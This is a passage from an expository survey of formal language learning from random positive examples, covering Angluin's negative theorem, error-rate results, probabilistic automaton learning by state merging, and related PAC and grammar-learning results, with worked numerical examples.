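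The extension also covers languages for which no program can decide membership. Suppose a program can list the members of a language, perhaps with long pauses. We can count the program's steps from the moment the first item appears, and give probability 2^(−k) to the item listed most recently at the k-th step. An item's probability is then the sum over all the steps at which it was the most recent. Ten steps are enough to find this sum to within 1/1,024, even if we never learn whether some other item will appear. Rossmanith (1999), in *Learning from Random Text*, states the general result that a learner can identify every set that a program can list if the distributions are fixed in advance.

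That is also the largest class that Gold's learner could identify from primitive recursive texts, where it too could rely on knowing how the source produced examples. Rossmanith considers fixed distributions a large departure from Gold's model. Clark thinks a criterion met by so many languages is much too weak to pick out a linguistically interesting class.

Vitányi and Chater point out that no list of the kind Angluin's theorem needs can include every computable distribution, although Heinz describes the theorem as covering the "recursive stochastic languages", which he defines as all computable distributions. Given any such list, we can construct a computable distribution that is missing from it. We reserve probability 2^(−i) for the i-th pair of strings and approximate the probability that the i-th distribution on the list gives to the first string of that pair. If the approximation is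 at most half of 2^(−i), we give the first string the full 2^(−i). Otherwise, we give the full amount to the second string. If the margin of error is small enough, the new distribution must differ from the i-th one on the i-th pair, so it differs from every distribution on the list.

### Examples that depend on one another

Sentences in a conversation are not independent draws, since one utterance affects the next. Horning had asserted that independence was not essential, and Clark gives a proof for the wider class of stationary and ergodic sources. A source is stationary if the probabilities of its sequences do not depend on when we start observing. Stationarity excludes a language in which words come into use and disappear, because a learner might start too late to hear some of them. A stationary source is ergodic if, with probability one, the long-run frequency of each string equals its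 probability.

The earlier proof uses independence only to show that the chance of missing one of the first n members shrinks to zero. With an ergodic source, a string with positive probability must have a positive long-run frequency, so it must eventually appear. The chance that it is missing from the first m examples therefore shrinks to zero as m grows, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

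Clark gives the example of a non-ergodic source that chooses one string at random and repeats it forever. For N, this source produces an endless run of 1s with probability 1/2, an endless run of 2s with probability 1/4, and so on. At any step, each number has the same probability as it would with independent draws. But the learner sees only one number, so no method could recover the language.

Ergodicity guarantees that every member will appear, but it doesn't limit how long that takes. For example, a source might draw a number from N and then, at each step, repeat the last number with probability 0.999 and otherwise make a fresh draw. This source is ergodic, and each number has the same long-run frequency as with independent draws. The bound for covering the first three numbers was 24 examples with independent draws, but the same kind of bound is about 24,000 for this source. To compute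 a suitable waiting time, the learner must therefore know something about how the examples depend on each other, as well as how common each string is.

Clark considers independence demonstrably false for the speech children hear and finds ergodicity much more plausible. Vitányi and Chater later proved a related result for computable ergodic Markov chains, in which each item's probability depends only on the previous item. Given a suitable list of such chains, their learner will, with probability one, identify the chain that generated the data.

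### Lower bounds on the probabilities

The learner of Osherson, Stob and Weinstein uses probabilities only to decide how long to wait, so it does not need their exact values. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, assume i.i.d. examples and a program that computes a positive lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. The learner can then compute its waiting times from these bounds.

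The learner can succeed without knowing the distribution if it knows lower bounds on the probabilities. Suppose it knows only that each number x in N has a probability of at least half of 2^(−x). The number 3 then has a probability of at least 1/16, and the learner waits 50 draws instead of 24 for the first three numbers, but it succeeds with every distribution on N that satisfies these bounds.

The version of N that gives a total of only 0.01 to the numbers above 3 violates the bounds, because 4 would need a probability of at least 1/32. Lowering the bounds to a thousandth of 2^(−x) would cover this version too, as long as the 0.01 is spread suitably, for instance by halving the probability from each number to the next. But the learner would then have to wait about 66,500 draws, instead of 65, before it could treat the absence of 4 as evidence.

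Kapur and Bilardi also have a version for cases in which the probabilities rise or fall steadily along a given ordering of the strings. Even if the learner knows no probabilities, an ordering can make the absence of some strings evidence that they are not in the language. For example, suppose 3 is at least as probable as 5 whenever both belong to the language. If both do belong, the chance of seeing ten 5s before the first 3 is at most 1 in 1,024. This helps the learner identify gaps below the largest number seen, but it does not separate {1, 2, 3} from N, because the numbers above 3 can become steadily rarer and have an arbitrarily small total probability.

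Some languages can be identified without information about probabilities. Angluin's 1980 condition for learning from every text relies on what she called a tell-tale, a finite part of a language that no smaller candidate inside that language contains. In the running example, {3} is a tell-tale for {1, 2, 3}, because neither {1} nor {1, 2} contains 3. Once a learner has seen a 3, it can guess {1, 2, 3} without risk of overgeneralizing.

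N has no tell-tale, because every finite subset of it is contained in some finite candidate language. Kapur and Bilardi developed a probabilistic version of the tell-tale, and their learner includes Angluin's 1980 learner as a special case. For a language like N, the learner still needs some information about how rare the members can be. Angluin proved in 1988 that random sampling from an unknown distribution does not provide this information.

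## 1988 to 2026: why random sampling from an unknown distribution does not help

The learners in the last section all had some advance information about the probabilities, such as exact values, approximations or lower bounds. Without it, a learner may know only that the examples are i.i.d. and that their distribution is valid, meaning that its support is one of the candidate languages. In 1988 Angluin proved that random sampling then makes no new class of languages identifiable. If a learner can identify a class for every valid distribution, then some learner can identify that class from every text.

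### The theorem and Angluin's condition

Kalavasis and colleagues restate the theorem for a list of languages that no learner can identify from every text. For every learner, there is a language on the list and a distribution whose support is exactly that language such that, with probability at least 1/3, the learner fails to settle on the language.

Conversely, i.i.d. draws from a valid distribution form a text with probability one, so a learner that succeeds on every text also succeeds on random draws. The same classes of languages are therefore learnable under either standard of success.

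Angluin had already characterized these classes in 1980. A tell-tale for a language L is a finite subset of L such that no language in the class both contains it and is a proper subset of L. A class satisfies Angluin's condition if every language in it has a tell-tale and one program can list the members of a tell-tale for any language in the class. A learner can identify the class from every text if and only if the class satisfies this condition.

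The learner can guess the first language on the list that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared. This guess never overgeneralizes. In the running example, N has no tell-tale, so the class fails the condition and Angluin's negative theorem applies.

### A distribution built in stages

We can prove a version of the theorem directly for the finite sets and N. Given any learner, we give each number a weight and, at the end, divide by the total weight to get probabilities.

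1. Give the number 1 a weight of 1.
2. Once 1 to k have weights, consider the distribution on {1, …, k} with these proportions. Find a number of draws m(k), larger than any chosen before, after which the learner names {1, …, k} with probability at least 3/4.
3. Give k + 1 a weight of 1/(8m(k)) or half the weight of k, whichever is smaller.
4. Return to step 2 with k + 1 in place of k.

If no suitable m(k) exists at some stage, the learner fails on that distribution over {1, …, k} with probability at least 1/4, because a learner that settled on the right set with probability above 3/4 would, from some draw onward, name it with probability above 3/4 at every draw. This completes the proof in that case.

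Otherwise every number receives a weight, and the support of the final distribution is N. Each weight is at most half the one before, so the weights of all numbers above k sum to at most twice the weight of k + 1, and hence to at most 1/(4m(k)). The total weight is at least 1, so a single draw exceeds k with probability at most 1/(4m(k)). The chance that any of the first m(k) draws exceeds k is therefore at most 1/4.

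If none of them does, the learner has seen i.i.d. draws from the distribution in step 2, and it names {1, …, k} with probability at least 3/4. So for every k, the learner wrongly names a finite set at draw m(k) with probability at least 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. The probability of at least one such error after any given draw is therefore at least 9/16, so the learner makes infinitely many of them with probability at least 9/16.

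The construction resembles Gold's adversary, who withheld each new number until the learner had named a finite set. But the adversary reacted to the learner's guesses, while this distribution is fixed before the first draw and depends only on the learner's method. It makes the later numbers rare instead of withholding them.

The learner in the last section shows how quickly the numbers must become rare. That learner's waiting times assume the halving probabilities for N, but it identifies every finite set whatever the probabilities of the members. The construction gives these values for it:

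| Finite set | Draws after which the learner names it with probability at least 3/4 | Weight of the next number |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 8 | 1/64 |
| {1, 2} | 90 | 1/720 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1,015 | 1/8,120 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 11,449 | 1/91,592 |

With these weights, the learner has about a 66 percent chance of naming {1, 2} at the 90th draw, even though the source can produce every positive integer.

The distribution is designed to defeat one particular learner, but the weights in the table are not strange enough for us to dismiss it as contrived, as Clark dismissed Gold's texts. After the first few numbers, each is about eleven times rarer than the one before. Even a source that makes each number three times rarer than the last defeats this learner with probability one. The learner starts to treat the absence of n as evidence against N after a number of draws that grows only a little faster than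 2^n, and n, which has a probability of about 1 in 3^n, has usually not appeared by then.

### How often a learner must fail

The proof above guarantees only a 1/4 probability of failure, because the learner might fail at step 2. If we replace the threshold of 3/4 with 1/2 and make the later weights even smaller, the guarantee rises to almost 1/2.

A learner can succeed with probability at least 1/2 for every valid distribution by using its examples as a fair coin. It splits the draws into successive pairs and guesses {1} until a pair contains two different numbers. Whatever the distribution, the smaller number in that pair is equally likely to come first or second. If it comes first, the learner guesses N from then on. If it comes second, the learner always guesses {1, …, m}, where m is the largest number so far. The learner achieves this guarantee only by choosing at random whether to risk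 overgeneralizing.

*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) proves the bound of 1/2 for every class that fails Angluin's condition. Its proof reworks Angluin's, which builds on Leonard Pitt's 1985 thesis about learners that flip coins. The proof turns a learner for random draws into a learner for arbitrary texts.

1. Given a text, flip a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes i flips, pass the i-th item of the text to the original learner as its first example. Repeat for each further example. If the new learner makes one flip per item of text, the item it needs has always arrived by the time it needs it.
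2. The original learner now receives i.i.d. examples, and each position in the text has probability 2^(−i). Every member of the language occurs somewhere in the text, so every member has a probability above zero and the distribution is valid. The original learner therefore succeeds as often as it does on random draws.
3. To remove the coin, work through all 2^t possible results of the first t flips and choose the most common guess. If the original learner succeeds with probability above 1/2, more than half of these results eventually lead to the correct guess, so the most common guess is correct.

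Any learner that succeeded with probability above 1/2 for every valid distribution would yield a learner that succeeds on every text. No learner can succeed on every text for a class that fails Angluin's condition, so the distributional learner cannot exist for such a class either.

The first step also turns a misleading text into a misleading distribution. If the text repeats 1 for 1,001 items, then 2 for 1,001 items, and so on, the resulting distribution gives 2 a probability of about 2^(−1001).

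### Why the positive theorems still hold

Horning's theorem and the theorems of 1986 to 1992 also concern random draws, but they fix the distributions before the learner is chosen. Each language comes with its own distribution, or with lower bounds on its probabilities, and we design a learner that uses this information. In Angluin's negative theorem, we must choose the learner first, and it has to work for any distribution chosen afterwards.

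Kalavasis and colleagues point out that the negative theorem holds even when the distributions are computable, meaning that a program can compute their probabilities. In the staged construction, for instance, if the learner is a program, we can find each m(k) by calculating how often the learner names {1, …, k}. This is consistent with Angluin's positive theorem about a list of computable distributions, because the distribution that defeats the learner is not on that list. Vitányi and Chater's argument showed that no such list can include every computable distribution.

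The learner also cannot estimate the missing information from its sample. No matter how often the learner has seen 1, 2 and 3, a source with support N can match their frequencies almost exactly and make 4 arbitrarily rare. A larger sample rules out some of these sources but leaves others in which 4 is even rarer.

The learner can therefore treat an absence as evidence only if it assumes a connection between each language and the probabilities of its members. This assumption can be as weak as Kapur and Bilardi's lower bounds.

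### Exponential error rates or none

Angluin's theorem concerns what happens in the limit. Kalavasis and colleagues asked how quickly the chance of a wrong guess falls as the sample grows. They say a learner identifies a class at rate R, where R(n) shrinks to zero, if for every valid distribution there are positive constants C and c such that the chance of a wrong guess after n draws is at most C × R(cn) for every n.

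Their Theorem 3.1 covers every countable list in which at least two different languages share a member. Without such a pair, one example is enough to identify the language. For every other list, exactly one of the following holds:

- For every function g(n) that grows more slowly than n, some learner identifies the class at rate e^(−g(n)), and no learner achieves a rate faster than e^(−n).
- No learner identifies the class at any rate.

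The class falls under the first case if and only if it satisfies Angluin's condition.

The limit of e^(−n) comes from samples that repeat one item. If two languages share an item that has probability 1/2 under both distributions, then with probability 2^(−n) the learner sees only that item in n draws and cannot tell the languages apart.

To approach this limit, Kalavasis and colleagues start with a learner that succeeds on every text. They split the sample into batches, run the learner on each one and look for an answer that it gives on at least 5/7 of them. For any valid distribution, there is a batch size at which the learner is right with probability at least 6/7. Once the batches are that large, the chance that the learner is right on too few of them falls exponentially with the number of batches. But the required size depends on the unknown distribution, so the batches must grow slowly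 with the sample size n. The number of batches then grows a little more slowly than n, so the rate is only almost exponential.

Learning can be slow even at an exponential rate, because the constants depend on the distribution. Suppose the candidates are only the finite sets {1}, {1, 2} and so on, and the learner guesses {1, …, m} as before. If the true set is {1, 2, 3} and 3 has probability 1/3, the chance of a wrong guess after 20 draws is about 0.03 percent. If 3 has probability 0.001, the chance is 98 percent. Both chances shrink exponentially with more draws, but a learner who does not know the distribution cannot tell how large a sample it needs.

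For classes that fail Angluin's condition, Angluin's theorem did not by itself rule out a learner whose error probability tends to zero, because such a learner can still make infinitely many mistakes. Kalavasis and colleagues ruled it out with another batching argument. Suppose that, for every valid distribution, a learner's chance of error eventually stayed below 1/2 by some margin. A majority vote over batches would then reduce the chance of error so quickly that, by the Borel-Cantelli lemma, the vote would be wrong only finitely often with probability one, which contradicts Angluin's theorem. So every learner has a valid distribution under which its chance of error keeps returning to 1/2 or arbitrarily close to it, and even the weaker kind of convergence in Horning's corollary is impossible for these classes.

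The obstacle disappears when each draw is labeled as belonging to the language or not. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, if every possible item also has a positive probability, a learner can identify the target language from any countable list at rate e^(−n), again without knowing the distribution.

Random sampling does help learners that must protect the privacy of their data. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one example has only a small effect on the probabilities of its outputs. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such learner can identify both N and N without the number 1 from every text. A text for N may contain 1 only once, and one example can't have enough effect on a private learner's output to settle the answer. With random draws, 1 keeps appearing, so the evidence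 for N accumulates. But the paper also proves that, even with random draws, private learners can identify only the classes that satisfy Angluin's condition.

### Learners with several guesses

Charikar and colleagues relaxed the goal by letting the learner make k guesses at each step. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses always include the true language. Two guesses are enough for the running example, because the learner can always guess both N and {1, …, m}.

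In general, k guesses are enough for a class if and only if we can divide the class into k parts that each satisfy Angluin's condition. For example, let the candidates be the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. The learner fixes an order on the integers and makes two guesses, the full set and the set that leaves out the first integer it has not yet seen. If the candidates also include the sets that leave out two integers, it needs a third guess. If they include every set that leaves out finitely many, no fixed number of guesses is enough.

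As with one guess, random sampling does not help a learner that is allowed k guesses. If k guesses are enough on every text, some learner achieves an exponential rate on random draws, if we ignore limits on what it can compute. If k guesses are not enough, every learner with k guesses fails on some valid distribution with probability at least 1/(k + 1).

With labelled data, a learner could test its k guesses on new examples and keep the best one. Positive examples do not allow this. If the true language is {1, 2, 3}, every new example fits both {1, 2, 3} and N, so when the guesses include both, testing them does not show whether N is too broad.

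### Data that fit no candidate

All these results assume that the source's support is exactly one of the candidate languages. In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) drop this assumption and allow any distribution. They define a candidate's error as the probability that a draw falls outside it. In what they call weak identification, the learner must find a candidate whose error is close to the lowest among the candidates.

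If some candidate attains the lowest error, a learner can achieve this goal at an almost exponential rate for any countable class, even one that violates Angluin's condition. But there may be no best candidate. For example, if the source produces every positive integer and the candidates are only the finite sets, adding an integer to any candidate lowers its error. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju constructed a class for which progress can be arbitrarily slow when there is no best candidate.

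Weak identification is possible for so many classes because it does not penalize overgeneralization. The error includes draws that fall outside the guess, but not members of the guess that the source never produces. In the running example, N contains every possible draw, so a learner can ignore the data, always guess N, and have zero error.

Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju therefore also study a stricter goal, minimal identification. The learner must find a candidate that has the lowest possible error and does not properly contain another candidate with the same error. When the support is one of the candidate languages, this is the same as ordinary identification, so Angluin's theorem applies again.

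For other sources, they proved that a learner can reach the stricter goal at an almost exponential rate if at least one of the best candidates has a tell-tale within the support. For example, if a source produces only 1 and 3, the smallest candidate with zero error is {1, 2, 3}. The set {3} is a tell-tale for it, and 3 will appear. But if a source produces all the even numbers, N is the only candidate with zero error, and it has no tell-tale. We can again defeat every learner by running the staged construction on the even numbers alone.

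## From the 1990s: how much data and computation are needed

The theorems so far guarantee success in the limit, but they give no practical bound on the number of examples, and Horning's enumeration is too slow for all but very small grammars. From the 1990s, researchers looked for better guarantees for particular families of languages. Many used probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner must bring its error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and the data and computation it uses may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

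### State merging

Most of the progress concerned probabilistic automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states and generates a string one letter at a time. Each state has fixed probabilities for stopping and for adding each letter. After adding a letter, the automaton moves to another state or stays in the same one. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the letter determine the next state. The supports of these automata are the regular languages.

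Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published a learning algorithm for deterministic automata, called Alergia, in 1994. It works by state merging.

1. Build a prefix tree, which has a node for every beginning of a string in the sample. At each node, record how many examples reach it, how many stop there and how many continue with each letter.
2. Accept the root as the first state. Then take the nodes next to the accepted states one at a time, and compare each with every accepted state. Two nodes are compatible if they stop and continue with each letter in similar proportions, and if the same is true of the nodes that follow them.
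3. If a node is compatible with an accepted state, merge the two by adding their counts, and merge the nodes that follow them in the same way. Otherwise, accept the node as a new state.
4. When no nodes are left, divide each count by the number of visits to its state to get the probabilities.

Suppose f₁ of the n₁ examples that reach one node stop there, and f₂ of n₂ at another. As Verwer and Hammerschmidt (2025), in *FlexFringe*, state the test, the proportions are similar if

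|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where the user chooses α. A smaller α makes the test more willing to merge.

For example, suppose the true language consists of all even-length strings of a's, including the empty string. In 1,000 examples, the lengths 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 occur 493, 262, 121, 63, 30, 16, 8 and 7 times. The prefix tree is a single chain, which begins as follows.

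| Node | Examples that reach it | Stop there | Continue with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1,000 | 493 | 507 |
| a | 507 | 0 | 507 |
| aa | 507 | 262 | 245 |
| aaa | 245 | 0 | 245 |
| aaaa | 245 | 121 | 124 |

With α = 0.05, the learner first compares the node a with the root. The proportions that stop are 0 and 49.3 percent, which differ by more than the tolerance of 10.3 percentage points, so a becomes a second state. The learner then compares aa with the root. The proportions, 51.7 and 49.3 percent, are close enough, and the later nodes also match, so it merges aa with the root, aaa with a, and so on down the chain.

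The resulting automaton has two states. The examples visit the first state 1,990 times and stop there 1,000 times, and they visit the second state 990 times without ever stopping there. The automaton generates exactly the strings of even length. The language of all strings of a's also contains every example, but the learner rejects it because 507 examples reached node a and none stopped there.

The learner did not know any probabilities in advance, and the regular languages fail Angluin's condition. The result does not contradict Angluin's negative theorem, because it requires the source to be a finite automaton. The staged construction in the last section could make each new item as rare as necessary, but a finite automaton keeps returning to the same few states, so the proportions that a learner sees near the start of strings also apply to strings too long to have appeared.

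Carrasco and Oncina (1999) show in *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* that the running time of their method grows only linearly with the sample size. To identify the automaton in the limit, the learner must make the test more tolerant of chance differences as the sample grows, by lowering α. Calera-Rubio, Carrasco and Oncina explain in *Tree Languages Arithmetic Compression* that α must shrink fast enough for the sum of n × α over all sample sizes n to be finite, as it is for α = 1/n³. By the Borel-Cantelli lemma, the learner then makes only finitely many mistakes.

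The guarantee offers little assurance for small samples. Verwer and Hammerschmidt illustrate their FlexFringe software with 20 strings that start with a and end with b. FlexFringe finds a three-state automaton that generates every string of this form. But all 20 strings have five letters, and the automaton gives the two-letter string ab a probability of 0.24. If the automaton were the true source, 20 draws would miss ab only 0.4 percent of the time. The sample is therefore better evidence for a narrower rule that allows only five-letter strings.

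When counts are this small, Alergia's test rarely rejects a merge. With α = 0.05, it would accept a node where none of 10 examples stop as compatible with one where all 3 stop. Verwer and Hammerschmidt say that Alergia therefore nearly always merges rare states, so their software can exclude them from merging. They use the software on software logs, which record what a program did and seldom contain negative examples.

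### Parity with noise

No efficient method can learn every deterministic probabilistic automaton if a common assumption in cryptography is correct. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) proved this in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, using a source that hides a set of positions.

The source produces n − 1 random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then counts the 1s in the secret positions and adds a final bit, which is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. With a fixed probability, such as 10 percent, it flips this final bit. If the secret positions are 1 and 3, the random bits 1011 contain two 1s in those positions, so the final bit is usually 0.

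A small automaton can do this with two rows of states, one for an even count and one for an odd count. It moves forward one step with each bit and changes rows whenever it produces a 1 in a secret position.

If a learner could approximate this distribution well and compute the probability of any string, it could predict the parity from any n − 1 bits by comparing the probabilities of the two possible endings. Without the flips, a learner could find the secret positions by solving linear equations, but the flips make many of the equations wrong. Kearns and colleagues assumed that, for some rate of flips, no efficient algorithm can learn parity functions. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman later found an algorithm that takes slightly less than exponential time, which is still too slow to refute the assumption.

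The hardness result applies only to learners that must compute probabilities. For learners that need only generate new strings with roughly the right frequencies, Kearns and colleagues proved hardness only for a much larger class of sources. The result also does not show that the language is hard to learn. The flips give every n-bit string a positive probability, so the language is the same whatever the secret positions are.

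### Polynomial bounds for distinguishable states

The automaton for noisy parity is hard to learn because some of its states are almost impossible to tell apart. Two states are μ-distinguishable if, for some string, the probability of producing exactly that string and then stopping differs by at least μ between them. In the even-length example, if the first state stops with probability 1/2, then μ is 1/2, because the second state never stops. For noisy parity with 50 bits and 10 percent flips, if the first position is in the secret set, the probabilities from the two states after the first bit differ by at most 3 in 10^15 for any string.

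Clark and Thollard (2004), in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata*, proved that a form of state merging needs only polynomial data and computation if the learner knows an upper bound on the number of states, a lower bound on μ, and an upper bound on the average length of the strings generated from any state.

The third bound is needed because they measure error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits it takes to encode an example with the learner's distribution instead of the true one. Suppose the source reaches some state in only one string out of 1,000 but then produces a million letters there on average. The learner may never see this state, yet an example contains 1,000 of its letters on average, so small errors in their probabilities add up to a large divergence.

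*Partially Distribution-Free Learning of Regular Languages from Positive Samples*, a companion paper by Clark and Thollard, aims to learn the language instead of its distribution. They argue that a learner should not have to handle every distribution, since speakers of a language produce the sentences that a child hears, and the distribution of these sentences depends on the language. For a class of languages defined by a type of automaton or grammar, they propose allowing only distributions that the probabilistic version of that automaton or grammar can generate and whose support is exactly the language. For regular languages, these are the distributions generated by deterministic probabilistic automata. The learner is not told which of these distributions its data come from.

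Clark and Thollard require the guess to be a subset of the true language, and the members it leaves out must have a total probability below ε. They require a subset because, as in Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju's weak identification, measuring error only by how often examples fall outside the guess would not penalize overgeneralization.

Their learner starts with a single state and adds others as follows.

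1. Draw a fresh batch of strings and trace each one through the states found so far. If a string reaches a letter for which the current state has no arrow, store the part of the string after that letter.
2. Choose a missing arrow that has collected enough of these endings, and compare their frequencies with those stored for each known state.
3. If there is a known state for which no ending's frequency differs by more than about μ/2, draw the arrow to that state. Otherwise, create a new state.
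4. Repeat with a new batch until no missing arrow collects enough endings, and leave the remaining arrows out.

With enough endings, every observed frequency is very likely to be within μ/4 of its true probability. Two samples then differ by more than μ/2 on at least one ending exactly when they come from different states. The learner's automaton is therefore a copy of part of the true one, so it cannot generate a string outside the language. The arrows it leaves out are so rarely used that the missing strings have a total probability below ε.

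Ignoring logarithms, the number of examples is proportional to n²k²/(μ²ε), where n is the number of states and k is the number of letters. For the even-length language with μ = 1/2 and ε = δ = 0.05, the full formula gives about 100,000 examples. If the first state stops with probability 0.02 instead of 1/2, the language is the same, but μ is 0.02 and the formula gives more than 80 million.

These bounds are for the worst case, but a small μ also causes problems in practice. In this second version, about 20 of 1,000 examples would stop at the root and none at the next node. Alergia's tolerance with α = 0.05 is 8.6 percentage points, so it would merge the two nodes and guess the language of all strings of a's. The tolerance would fall below the true difference of 2 points only after about 18,600 examples. State merging overgeneralizes when two states are too similar for the sample to separate.

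A limit on the number of states leaves only finitely many candidate languages, and every finite class satisfies Angluin's condition, so positive examples would be enough in the limit even without an assumption about their source. Clark and Thollard need the assumption to bound the amount of data and computation required.

They consider the main weakness of their result to be that n counts the states of the source, which may have many more than the language requires. A worked example in *Learning probabilistic finite automata* (de la Higuera, 2013) shows the difference. From 1,000 strings of a's and b's, Alergia finds two states, one for an even number of b's so far and the other for an odd number. The source stops on about 50 percent of visits to the first state and 68 percent of visits to the second. Because it can stop in either state, its language is the set of all strings over a and b,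 which requires only one state.

Clark and Thollard also acknowledge that μ can be exponentially small. They regard both limitations as unavoidable because of the known hardness results.

### Context-free grammars

Context-free grammars are harder to learn because one phrase can contain another, and the strings do not show where each phrase begins and ends. If the learner sees this structure, state merging still works. Carrasco, Oncina and Calera-Rubio use automata that read a tree from its leaves to its root. For any context-free grammar, some automaton of this kind recognizes the set of derivation trees.

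*Identification with Probability One of Stochastic Deterministic Linear Languages* (de la Higuera and Oncina, 2003) presents a polynomial-time algorithm for learning a restricted class, deterministic linear grammars, from strings alone. In a linear grammar, each rule leaves at most one symbol to rewrite, as in S → aSb. In a deterministic linear grammar, the next letter also determines which rule to use. Such grammars can generate the language of all strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which no finite automaton can do. The algorithm finds the right rules with probability one in the limit, but de la Higuera and Oncina did not prove that a polynomial number of examples is enough.

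For some other grammars, even unlimited data would not reveal the rule probabilities. In one such grammar, S becomes Ta with probability p and aT with probability 1 − p, and T always becomes aa. The first choice gives the structure (aa)a and the second gives a(aa), but the string is aaa either way. A learner can identify the language and the distribution over strings but not p.

Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, developed a numerical test of whether a grammar's rule probabilities can change slightly without changing the probabilities of the strings. By this test, strings do not determine the rule probabilities of a general probabilistic context-free grammar, although they do for some more restricted models.

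The problem is easier when there is a word that only one grammatical symbol can produce. Suppose T becomes aa half the time and the word t otherwise. The source then produces ta with probability p/2 and at with probability (1 − p)/2, so a learner can work out p from the frequencies of these two strings. The learner can also tell where T can occur from the contexts in which t appears.

Clark and Fijalkow (2020), in *Consistent Unsupervised Estimators for Anchored PCFGs*, built a learner on this idea. A grammar is anchored if every symbol to be rewritten has a word of its own in this sense. If an anchored grammar also satisfies certain limits on ambiguity, their estimates of its rule probabilities converge to the true values as the sample grows. This guarantee, too, holds only in the limit, though they report good results on finite samples of artificial data.

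### Knowing when to stop

A learner in Gold's setting cannot tell whether its current guess is final. Peter Rossmanith and Thomas Zeugmann showed that partial knowledge of the distribution of examples can solve this problem. Zeugmann calls the approach stochastic finite learning in *From Learning in the Limit to Stochastic Finite Learning* (2006). The learner decides how many examples to read, makes a single guess and stops. The guess must be exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ.

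The main example is the pattern languages. A pattern is a string of letters and variables, such as 0x1x, and its language contains every string made by replacing each variable with a nonempty string, using the same replacement each time the variable occurs. Angluin had already shown that a learner can identify these languages from every text.

Rossmanith and Zeugmann start from an algorithm by Steffen Lange and Rolf Wiehagen that uses only the shortest examples seen so far. The algorithm keeps the letter wherever these examples agree and puts a variable wherever they differ. It uses the same variable in two positions if the letters there match in every example. For example, it obtains 0x1x from 0010 and 0111.

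The learner must therefore wait for examples in which each variable becomes a single letter. If α is now the probability that a replacement has one letter, a pattern with k variables produces such examples with probability α^k. With α = 1/2 and 20 variables, this is about one in a million.

To decide when to stop, the learner needs a lower bound on α and an upper bound on β, the probability that two single-letter replacements are the same letter. From these bounds and the length of its current guess, it calculates an upper bound C on the average number of examples needed. After 2C examples, it has found the right pattern with probability at least 1/2. Each further block of 2C examples at least halves the chance of failure, so five blocks in total are enough for 95 percent confidence.

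Suppose the pattern is 0x1x, α and β are both 1/2, and the learner uses these values as its bounds. It needs to see 0010 and 0111, which takes six examples on average. Its formula requires about 1,650, mainly because the formula allows for as many variables as the pattern has symbols. If the learner knew that there was only one variable, about 127 would be enough.

The guarantee holds only if the assumed bound on α is correct. Suppose replacements usually have two letters and only one in 10,000 has a single letter, but the learner assumes that α is at least 1/2. It will probably first settle on 0xy1xy, for which its formula requires about 7,400 examples. There is a 48 percent chance that none of these contains a single-letter replacement, in which case the learner stops with a pattern that is too narrow.

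Zeugmann also describes a learner for rules that fix the values of some yes-or-no features and leave the others free. The learner keeps every condition that has held in all the examples so far, so its rule may be too narrow but is never too broad. If 1,000 features are free and each is independently "yes" half the time, the learner needs at most 13 positive examples on average. If each free feature is "yes" only 1 percent of the time, the bound rises to 789, because the learner takes longer to see a "yes" for every free feature. If the learner is given limits on this frequency, it can again calculate when to stop.

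## 2007 to 2017: identifying the distribution and the debate about child language

Angluin's 1988 learner identified the distribution of the examples, and therefore also the language, which is the distribution's support. From 2007, the psychologist Nick Chater and the computer scientist Paul Vitányi applied this approach to how children learn language. A child has to learn what people are likely to say, as well as which sentences the grammar allows.

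Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011), in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, distinguish discriminative learners, which look for the boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, from generative learners, which estimate how probable each sentence is to be produced by the source. Grammatical sentences alone don't show where the boundary lies, but they are evidence about the probabilities, provided they are a sample from the source.

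A learner that identifies the exact distribution also identifies the language, but a learner with only a close approximation may still be badly wrong about what the language excludes.

### Predicting with every computable hypothesis

In *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, Chater and Vitányi (2007) assume that everything a child hears comes from some computer program that receives random coin flips as input. They encode the speech as a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the program defines a distribution μ over such sequences. The sentences may depend on one another. The language may even change over time, as Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) point out in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*.

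The learner does not know μ, so it combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives short programs more weight. Imagine feeding random bits to a general-purpose computer as its program. The probability that the output begins with the sequence x is

λ(x) = the sum of 2^(−l(y)) over all programs y whose output begins with x,

where l(y) is the length of y in bits. After seeing x, the learner predicts that the next bit is 0 with probability λ(x0)/λ(x). In 1978 Ray Solomonoff proved a limit on the total error of these predictions:

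s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

Here s_j is the squared difference between the probabilities that λ and μ give to a 0 at position j, averaged over the sequences that μ might produce. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ, so it measures how complex the source is. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the sum of s_j over all positions is at most 347. On average, the learner's probabilities can then be off by at least 0.1 at no more than about 34,700 positions in the infinite sequence.

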